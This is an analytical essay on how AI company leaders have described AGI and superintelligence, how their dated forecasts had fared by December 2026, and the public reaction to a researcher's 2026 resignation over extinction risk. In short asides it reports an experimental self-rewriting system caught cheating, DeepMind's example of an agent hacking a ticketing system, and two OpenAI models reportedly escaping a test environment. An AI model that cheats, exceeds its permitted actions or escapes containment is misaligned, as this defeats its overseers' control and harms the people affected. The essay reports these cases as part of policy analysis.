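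More recent evidence from American states suggests the opposite. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, although 48% of the research literature used for comparison did. The committees still gave present harms little attention. They tended to discuss risks only briefly and consistently emphasised benefits more. In these states, enthusiasm about AI is more likely than fear of extinction to have distracted from present harms.

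Congress has been more open to warnings about the distant future, but it has also considered present harms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence on six Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. In Europe, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists in AI governance, who advise on policy. Their main worries for democratic societies were concentration of power (55%), disinformation (46%) and algorithmic discrimination (41%), and several said they were more concerned about near-term risks than existential ones.

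*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) covers far more politicians, in 33 parliaments, but only what they said about AI and work, so extinction was very unlikely to come up. Lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of their talk about threats. Of their discussion of regulation and restriction, 36.1% was about copyright and protection for the media and creative industries. Only 13.0% was about algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight, the category closest to Hanna and Bender's complaint about software that underpays workers. The topics that received more attention than this category were also present-day concerns.

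## The essays of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei

Altman and Amodei both signed the extinction statement in May 2023, but in the autumn of 2024 each published an essay on his personal website about how well AI could turn out. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" appeared on 23 September, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" followed in October. Both men later returned to the subject in a different tone, and by December 2026 the dates for some of their forecasts had arrived.

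### Two hopeful essays

Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long and confident throughout. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age" will bring "next leap in prosperity"*, Altman promised, among other things, personal assistants, customised education, help with healthcare and eventually scientific discoveries that AI makes on its own. Further ahead, he expected people to fix the climate, found a space colony and discover "all of physics".

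Most of the attention went to Altman's remark that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)". Morris (2024) put it in the headline of *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’ away*. But the timeframe is vague. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, calculated that 3,000 days would end in December 2032, but that anything short of 10,000 days, which would end in 2052, could count as "a few thousand". Altman also said it might take longer.

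Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is roughly 15,000 words long and full of qualifications. He avoids the term AGI, which he considers imprecise and loaded with hype, and writes about "powerful AI". He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

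Most of the essay is about the five to ten years after that. Amodei's main argument concerns biology. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, and often years after they could have been made. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that the main limit on discoveries is a shortage of talent. He guesses that if AI supplied the talent, discoveries could come at least ten times faster, and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

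Amodei expects AI to bring treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer, cures for most mental illness and a human lifespan of about 150 years. For poor countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% economic growth a year. He is less sure of this growth than of the medical advances, and even less sure about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently favour democracy, and writes that democracy's triumph is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely".

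Neither essay discusses human extinction. Altman briefly mentions several dangers, including lost jobs and AI so scarce that "wars get fought over" it. Amodei says he usually talks about risks because people can still change them, but that he is setting them aside here to describe a future worth working for.

### Barkett's comparison

In *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), Emilio Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, reads the two essays as attempts to establish a sociotechnical imaginary, a publicly performed vision of a desirable future. Barkett finds that the essays share four rhetorical moves, although Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist.

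Barkett reads both men as disclaiming prophecy and then practising it. Amodei complains about AI leaders who talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then predicts the defeat of most diseases. Barkett's example from Altman is weaker because it concedes a risk without disclaiming anything. Altman admits that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" and immediately turns to the "tremendous" upside. A better example is Altman's remark that the future will be too bright for anyone to do it justice in writing now, since he immediately goes on to write about space colonies.

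The essays also present AGI as inevitable. Altman places the Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and describes the "path" to it. Barkett points out that a path exists before anyone decides to walk it. Amodei argues that ordinary intuitions about fairness lead towards democracy and the rule of law, that "this is where humanity was already headed", and that AI can get people there sooner. Barkett worries that this makes decisions by particular companies and investors look like the course of history, so that anyone who wants slower development, or different people in charge, seems behind the times and never gets a proper answer. Belsunces Gonçalves connects the same rhetoric to fundraising, because investors will hurry to invest if they believe that a change is certain and that their chance to profit from it will soon end.

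Both essays leave more room for choice than Barkett allows. Barkett treats Altman's three-word history of the field, "deep learning worked", as hiding the decisions behind it, but Altman adds in the next sentence that "we dedicated increasing resources to it". Amodei presents an "eternal 1991" as the optimistic result of a strategy that would be "very difficult to achieve", while Barkett reads the phrase as a claim that AI will make the victory of democracy permanent. The charge of inevitability has better support near the start of Amodei's essay, where he writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because market forces drive it.

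Barkett next describes how each writer concedes a risk within an optimistic story. Altman grants that AI will change labour markets significantly, but says he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and adds that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter. Amodei lists five things that could hold AI back, including the speed of experiments and a lack of data, but still predicts a tenfold acceleration. Barkett thinks the numbers make guesses look like calculations.

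This is fair to Altman, but less so to Amodei. Barkett's useful test of Amodei's opening disclaimers is whether they narrow the claims that follow. Amodei's five limits do narrow his claims. Because experiments take time, he is "very skeptical" that biology could make a century of progress in one year, and he thinks practical obstacles will probably prevent human minds from being copied into computers within his ten-year horizon.

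Finally, the essays imply that the companies are indispensable. Neither man discusses competitors, revenue or obligations to investors. Altman writes that "we need to drive down the cost of compute", where "we" could mean humanity, the industry or OpenAI. Amodei's plan for keeping democracies ahead depends on "close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments". Each man describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his, so he doesn't need to say that the world needs his company. Barkett contrasts this with governments, which have to claim authority over the future openly and can lose it at an election. This is the most convincing part of the reading, because any reader can check what both essays leave out.

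Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures have good reason to sound different, so the similarity probably comes from their shared position. A company that builds a powerful technology under few rules, with a lot of money at stake, tends to write this way whoever runs it.

Barkett's reading of two essays is limited evidence that the position of OpenAI and Anthropic explains why the essays are similar. Nobody else independently coded the texts to check for the same four moves. Barkett says that no other company is in quite the same position, which leaves no case for comparison. If a futurist without a company wrote in the same way, the conventions of optimistic writing about technology would explain the similarity better. A close reading also cannot show whether anyone believed the essays. Barkett accepts this and describes them as attempts to establish a vision, which may or may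 not have succeeded.

### Investors and governments as readers

A simpler explanation is that chief executives write such essays to reassure investors and officials. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and humanitarian goals make hostile regulation less likely. Barkett calls this "not wrong" but incomplete, because the essays also help create the role of trusted steward of humanity's future, which the executives then fill. Disclosure rules might be enough if the essays are only public relations, but if they create authority, Barkett thinks the public needs forums where companies have to defend their interests openly as interests.

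Siegler noted that when Altman published his essay, OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion and world leaders were about to begin their annual debate at the United Nations. He thought the debate was the more likely reason for the timing, and read the essay as an appeal to governments for help with energy and other infrastructure.

Altman's blog posts from the following year are more openly about money. In "Three Observations", posted in February, Altman (2025) argued that the value of AI rises much faster than its intelligence, so he saw no reason for the exponential growth in investment to end soon. In "Abundant Intelligence", posted in September, he suggested that 10 gigawatts of computing power might allow AI to cure cancer or to tutor every student on earth, and that the world should build enough to do both. He also promised news about how OpenAI would pay for it and called more computing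 power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

Signalling explains these posts better than it explains "Machines of Loving Grace", since investors have little use for several thousand words on neuroscience and the justice system, though these might appeal to potential recruits. The two accounts are also compatible, because an appeal to governments works better if officials already see the person making it as a guide to the future, which is the authority Barkett describes. Showing that the essays produced that authority would require studying the officials.

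### Altman's later posts

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the arrival of superintelligence had begun: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The singularity is an imagined point at which self-improving machines speed up change so much that no one can predict it. As evidence, Altman said that researchers already used AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expected the change to feel gradual, and people to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

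In 2024 Altman wrote that most jobs would change more slowly than people thought, but he later expected "whole classes of jobs going away", in a world rich enough to consider new policies in response. He proposed that developers first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to reliably pursue what people really want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He also gave OpenAI a more prominent place than before, describing it as primarily "a superintelligence research company".

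In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman's essay puts alignment first but does not describe what would happen if nobody solved it, although OpenAI had named human extinction as a possible result only two years earlier. In Fortune, Kahn (2025) agreed that the takeoff might have begun but was less sure that it would be gentle. He cited the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, whose makers had caught it trying to cheat.

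On 8 June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a plan for what they called the company's third phase. OpenAI had started with research and then become a product company. OpenAI said its main task now was to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy enough for everyone to use. Altman and Pachocki set three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to speed up the economy while sharing the gains widely, and to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". They compared AI with the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s and brought large but uneven benefits.

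The plan is less open than the 2024 essay to the criticism that it treats the future as inevitable. Altman and Pachocki write that a good future "will not happen automatically" and that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. They also want an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. OpenAI had proposed an international inspectorate in 2023, but the plan makes slowing down one of the organisation's stated purposes. They do not say who would decide when to slow down, or whether OpenAI would do so before its rivals. Meanwhile, an automated researcher would speed up development. They justify it partly on safety grounds, because they expect to need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment.

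Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that Altman published this post alongside the announcement that OpenAI had filed to sell shares to the public. The filing gave investors a particular reason to read the post.

### Amodei turns to the risks

On 26 January 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words. It is mostly about what could go wrong with AI, whereas his earlier essay was mostly about the benefits. He warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. In passages quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to think about the risks of AI as they would the risks of that country.

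In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that Amodei had been warning for years about the dangers the essay described: biological weapons, systems that escape human control, mass unemployment and the concentration of wealth and power. Kahn found the remedies more newsworthy. Amodei called for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at the unusually large profits he expected AI companies to make, and told billionaires that if they opposed a good version of such a tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He wanted AI companies to steer their customers towards doing more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs. He thought that in the long run companies might be able to keep paying people whose work no longer had economic value. Anthropic's co-founders had all promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

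Some of these proposals would cost Anthropic little at first. The company was losing money and had told investors it expected to break even by the end of 2028, so it would not owe a tax on profits for some time. Kahn also called the essay partly a "novella-length marketing message", because Amodei repeatedly cited the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as a protection against various dangers, and that document helps distinguish Claude from its competitors. Kahn did not think Amodei was insincere. The safety measures had made the models more reliable, which business customers wanted anyway.

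Barkett's paper does not cover this essay, and only some of the paper's findings would apply to it. Risk is the essay's subject, so it is hard to describe risk as a concession within an optimistic story. The sense of inevitability remains. Amodei saw "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the changes in public mood, in a passage that Glenn Lockwood copied into his online notes. Amodei granted that the trend was "not certain" to continue. In 2024 he had left readers to infer Anthropic's importance, but he now made it part of the argument.

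Amodei also repeated a widely reported forecast from May 2025, when he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He accused companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming, an odd contrast with his earlier essay predicting the end of most disease.

### How the forecasts have fared

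Many promises in these essays have no date, but the table lists eight that do, or that events can otherwise test.

| Forecast | Made by | Record to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can prove unsolved theorems, perhaps by 2026 | Amodei, October 2024 | Met |
| AI writes up to 90% of code within six to nine months | Amodei, early 2025, according to Kahn | Largely met at Anthropic, missed elsewhere |
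| Systems that can work out "novel insights", likely in 2026 | Altman, June 2025 | Met |
| Robots that can do tasks in the real world, perhaps in 2027 | Altman, June 2025 | Not yet due |
| AI more capable than everyone, perhaps in one to two years | Amodei, January 2026, according to Axios | Open until January 2028 |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone in one to five years | Amodei, May 2025, according to Axios | Open until May 2030 |
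| Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | Altman, September 2024, according to Siegler | Open until at least December 2032 |
| 50 to 100 years of medical progress, five to ten years after powerful AI | Amodei, October 2024 | Too early to judge |

Mathematics has provided the clearest success. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The result meets one part of Amodei's definition of powerful AI within the earliest year he gave, although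 Alpöge guided the approach. It also satisfies Altman's forecast of novel insights.

Amodei's forecast about code was correct for his own company but not for most others. In January 2026, Kahn put the share of code written by AI at about 20% to 40% in most businesses, up from almost nothing three years earlier. An executive whose staff build the newest tools and use them every day may easily overestimate how quickly everyone else will adopt them.

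Belsunces Gonçalves describes AGI promises as nearly impossible to verify in the present. That description fits Altman's "few thousand days" but not these results, which are consistent with the limits Amodei listed. A proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it quickly, while a cancer drug needs trials in patients and an economy changes only as fast as its businesses do. Amodei had predicted that intelligence would face such delays, which is another reason to think his qualifications did more than make the essay sound reasonable.

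Amodei's medical forecast is hard to judge because its timeline begins only when powerful AI exists, and whether it exists yet is debatable. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis is better at mathematics than most Nobel Prize winners. But Amodei's definition also requires the system to work alone for days or weeks, as a capable employee would, and Claude had Alpöge's guidance. Even if the timeline began in 2026, the cures would not be due until between 2031 and 2036. The same applies to 20% growth in poor countries, which Amodei called a goal and said would not happen by default.

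The forecast about jobs is less definite than the headlines about it. Axios wrote in 2025 that AI could "wipe out" the jobs, and Kahn wrote in 2026 that it would eliminate them, but the sentence Axios quoted from Amodei's essay uses the word "disrupt". A job can be disrupted without being lost, so the essay's forecast could come true without much unemployment. The 2025 version is easier to test because it included an unemployment rate. Amodei gave the same range of one to five years both times, eight months apart. Read literally, that moves the final date from May 2030 to January 2031.

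## How Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have stated their goals

OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build advanced AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft were already making large profits from advertising and software when their executives announced similar goals, so those executives also had to explain how superhuman AI would fit the existing business. Meta's and Microsoft's executives did this partly by warning against a kind of AI that others might build.

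### DeepMind and Google

Demis Hassabis pitched DeepMind to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan: "Solve intelligence", then "Use it to solve everything else". In a conversation at Stanford, he recalled that people were "quite confused" but said "we really meant it" (McDowell, 2026). In Entman's terms, the slogan contains no warning and frames everything that people have failed to solve as the problem, a shortage of intelligence as the cause, and DeepMind as the remedy.

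When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reporters had much less information to work with. The company's website was a single page about "general-purpose learning algorithms". AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) quoted it without comment and cited reports of a price between $400 million and $500 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* treated the purchase mainly as a way to make Google's products smarter.

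The only sign that DeepMind's founders saw unusual stakes was that the sale was reportedly conditional on Google setting up an ethics board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* responded, "So we're good! Nothing to worry about here." The writer did not know who would sit on the board or when Google would consult it, and pointed out that DeepMind had mostly used its software in e-commerce and gaming. But the writer thought oversight was a good idea, and that Google's motto, "Don't be evil", might not be enough.

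Hassabis was more open about his ambitions after the sale. IBTimes UK reported that he described DeepMind at a Google event as "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI", with more than 100 research scientists. Unlike Apollo, which was a government programme, DeepMind now belonged to Google, whose main business was advertising.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The match made the front page of the New York Times, and people in China followed it intensely. Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening, possibly because the two countries understand the game differently.

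### The 2025 post on AGI

On 2 April 2025, DeepMind described the dangers in much more detail in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, where Dragan, Shah and colleagues introduced a long technical paper on safety. They defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and thought it could arrive "within the coming years". They expected it to speed up drug discovery, improve diagnosis and let small organisations take on problems that only large ones could afford to tackle.

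Google DeepMind named four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks) and concentrated on the first two. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to do harm. Misalignment means that the AI pursues a goal its users did not intend. In DeepMind's example, someone asks an AI to book cinema tickets and it hacks the ticketing system to take seats that other people have already booked. The company proposed technical remedies, such as restricting access to dangerous abilities and using one AI system to monitor another, and was already working on most of them.

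Dragan and colleagues wrote in the post that "even a small possibility of harm must be taken seriously and prevented". Taken literally, that standard would rule out almost any powerful technology, but the remedies they proposed were less strict, and they did not discuss delaying AGI.

Journalists covered this material very differently. In Fortune, the full headline of Nolan's (2025) *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* also included a warning of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". The company's post summarizing the paper contains neither the year nor that phrase, so its readers got a milder account than Fortune's. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) contrasted the call for caution with the Trump administration's wish to beat China. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind outlines safety framework for future AGI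 development* (2025) praised the paper as one of the company's "clearest commitments yet" on AGI safety.

### Hassabis in 2026

In May 2026, Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he chose the words to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently. He admitted that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative". Executives rarely confirm that they chose a phrase for its effect on the news. Hassabis may still have meant it, and he repeated it in writing two months later.

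*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay Hassabis published in July, put the impact of AGI at perhaps ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023, warned of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and losing control of systems that improve themselves. He also gave a cause that the 2025 post had left out, "an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". This is unusually frank, since Google is one of the competitors.

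Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates Wall Street brokers under government oversight. Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Developers would provide most of the money and help to design the first tests, which raises a question about the body's independence. He wanted independent experts on the board and, eventually, tests that the companies had not seen.

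Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories on his plan, according to Axios' exclusive interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the new body would be operating by the end of the year. Axios treated the plan as a serious policy proposal and compared it with Amodei's call for an agency that could block unsafe models. TechRadar wrote in the headline of *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* that it was "all starting to feel a bit Skynet", a reference to the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

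Three weeks later, Hassabis, who had asked for "time and space" to get AGI right, stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became DeepMind's chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of the Gemini models. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google's next flagship model was months late and that several leading researchers had left. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

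In June, Hassabis expected AGI in three to five years, but by October he expected it in two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Because four months had passed, the middle of the range moved only about 14 months earlier, from about June 2030 to about April 2029. In the October interview, he also said that bad regulation was worse than none and that rushed laws would almost certainly be bad. This is consistent with his July plan, in which testing would start as a voluntary scheme.

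Hassabis's definition of AGI is harder to meet than the one in the 2025 post. He requires "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", while Dragan and colleagues required "most cognitive tasks". He has also suggested an "Einstein Test", which very few people could pass. As Kanchwala describes it in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, a system would pass if it could work out general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911.

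### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced in January 2024 that the company would try to build general intelligence, release it responsibly as open source and make it widely available. He told The Verge that he had no short definition of the term and cared most about the breadth of a system's abilities. He had also concluded that Meta would need general intelligence to make the products it wanted.

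By 30 July 2025, Meta was calling its goal superintelligence. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter on the company's website, Zuckerberg wrote that "developing superintelligence is now in sight", but again did not define the term. As evidence, he said that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves.

In his letter, Zuckerberg focused on who will direct superintelligence. He claimed that others in the industry wanted to use it centrally to automate "all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". Meta, he said, would instead give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals, from making things to being a better friend. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time "creating and connecting". He also thought people's main computers would be glasses that can see and hear what the wearer sees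 and hears. Meta sells such glasses and profits from the time people spend connecting on its social networks.

Zuckerberg did not name or quote the companies he had in mind. Readers might have thought of OpenAI, whose Charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, but that definition measures ability and does not commit anyone to central control. In June 2026 OpenAI also promised everyone "a personal AGI". The two futures in Zuckerberg's letter are also less separate than he suggests. A shop owner with a personal superintelligence might well need fewer staff, so millions of people pursuing their own goals could automate much work without any central plan.

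Some outlets repeated Meta's contrast with its rivals largely as Zuckerberg had drawn it. Entrepreneur put it in a headline, *Here's How Meta's AI Superintelligence Effort Is Different* (Shibu, 2025). Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt "so underwhelming" when the spending was so large. TechSpot noted that Zuckerberg had published the letter just before Meta's quarterly results and had given few details about products.

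Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he did not describe, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, took this as a sign that Meta might be retreating from its earlier policy. Zuckerberg did not strictly contradict himself, since in 2024 he had promised only to release general intelligence "responsibly". But openness was central to the 2024 announcement, and he now presented it as something to limit. A company that keeps a model to itself can also charge for it, and the letter gives readers no way to distinguish that motive from concern about safety.

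### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

On 6 November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now ran Microsoft's AI division, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft had recently revised its agreement with OpenAI, in which it had invested since 2019. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) described humanist superintelligence as advanced AI that would "always work for, in service of, people and humanity more generally".

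He said it would tend to specialise in particular fields and would not be "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". His main example was medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of the difficult cases published in the New England Journal of Medicine, while human doctors solved about 20% at most. He thought several specialised systems would be easier to control than one that could do everything.

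In Suleyman's view, nobody knows how to control a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers. He wrote that no developer or safety researcher he had met had "a reassuring answer". Competition is part of the cause, since developers with less safe models may be able to move faster. He wrote that "humans matter more than AI" and proposed combining Microsoft's narrower systems with coordination among companies and governments.

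The limits may be sensible, but they make "superintelligence" a poor fit. Suleyman described superintelligence as a system that would keep learning and surpass people "across all conceivable activities". A program that only diagnoses illness, however well, does not meet that description. His first application, an AI companion that helps everyone to learn, work and feel supported, is not confined to one field. He also did not say how much autonomy would be too much, so outsiders would struggle to show that Microsoft had broken its rule.

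Suleyman wrote that Microsoft rejected "narratives about a race to AGI", but reporters used that narrative anyway. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described a company trying to catch up in a crowded race. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) focused on Microsoft's independence from OpenAI. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) also described Microsoft as joining the race, but stressed that it would accept less capable AI to keep humans in control. Suleyman told Albergotti that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". The Verge's headline for *Microsoft AI says it’ll make superintelligent AI that won’t be terrible* (Roth, 2025) ended with "for humanity".

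In his announcement, Suleyman promised AI that would "support and grow human roles, not take them away". According to a 2026 Fortune headline, he predicted that AI would automate all white-collar work within 18 months. He could have meant that people would keep their jobs and do them differently, but the forecast sounds much like the future Zuckerberg had attributed to Meta's rivals.

### Why companies began to write about superintelligence

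Safe Superintelligence made superintelligence its stated purpose before Meta and Microsoft did. Sutskever launched the company with two partners in June 2024, the month after he left OpenAI, and announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product. Not every AI company adopted this goal. When Musk launched xAI in July 2023, for example, the company said its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe.

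One explanation for the shift from "AGI" to "superintelligence" is that AI improved until AGI no longer seemed ambitious enough. Suleyman's text supports this, since he treated AGI as the point where machines match people and superintelligence as what comes after. Yet in 2025 neither he nor Zuckerberg claimed that anyone had reached AGI. The explanation fits late 2026 better, when Brockman was welcoming reporters to the "AGI era" and a company that wanted a distant goal needed a term other than "AGI".

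Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI* that companies' definitions are "political instruments" that direct attention to certain abilities and make existing business models look legitimate. If superintelligence is always just out of reach, a company can market each small improvement as a step towards it and put off questions about audits, liability and compensation for harm. This argument describes how companies benefit, but it is not evidence of why executives chose the word "superintelligence". Suleyman raised hard questions about control, though he did not mention liability or compensation.

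The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI may be a third reason for the use of "superintelligence." Unlike that word, "AGI" had financial consequences for both companies, which might have made OpenAI's executives more comfortable with the newer term. The contract explains the timing of Microsoft's announcement better than its vocabulary, since the revised agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI by name. It doesn't explain Meta's choice, because Meta was not a party to the contract.

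Competition probably explains more of what Meta and Microsoft did. Both were behind OpenAI, which people had associated with AGI for years. A more distant goal let them present themselves as leaders of a different project, and the adjectives "personal" and "humanist" helped set them apart from their rivals and each other. They were also competing for researchers, and Suleyman ended his essay by inviting readers to apply for jobs.

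Critics of the industry also adopted the term "superintelligence". In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, published a Statement on Superintelligence that called for a prohibition, as Fletcher and Khan note. Google DeepMind kept the older term, AGI. It describes AGI on its website as a possible source of "one of the greatest transformations in history", and Hassabis refers to AGI throughout his July essay and never to superintelligence. He has had less need of a second term because his definition of AGI is so demanding.

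## The warnings of September 2026 and the argument that they are a sales pitch

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Within hours, a senior colleague who was staying at Anthropic replied that Coxon was right. The exchange revived an old accusation that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful.

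### What Coxon and Hubinger wrote

Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's argument was more specific than most summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

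In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This sounds milder than his post, where he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", but the two statements are compatible if he believed that Anthropic was racing carefully and that racing at all was irresponsible.

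Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought the company was sincerely trying but still lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

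None of them meant that the current version of Claude was about to kill anyone. Queally (2026) quotes a clarification, apparently Hubinger's, in which the writer rated the risk from present models as low and said the worry was superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. The 10% figure is a personal estimate about a system that does not exist yet, so no past record can confirm it. Axios warned its readers that such claims were "impossible to validate or appraise", but still thought members of Congress should know about them.

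### The companies, the press and the president

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune (2026) carried, but their leaders had already voiced similar fears. In July, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Hubinger's post was therefore less of a break with his employer than it looked, although few employees of any AI company give a numerical estimate of the chance that their industry will kill everyone.

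Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026). An AP story on the PBS website reported the views as 100 million people, but one person can view a post several times. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the figure with views of posts about two earlier resignations over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

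Coxon offered little new information, and Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the reaction to his "not-at-all breaking news". Lichtenberg suggests two reasons for the reaction. American opinion had turned against data centres in early 2026, so Coxon had an audience that already distrusted the industry. His post may also have started what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

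Politicians on the American right and left took the warning seriously. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

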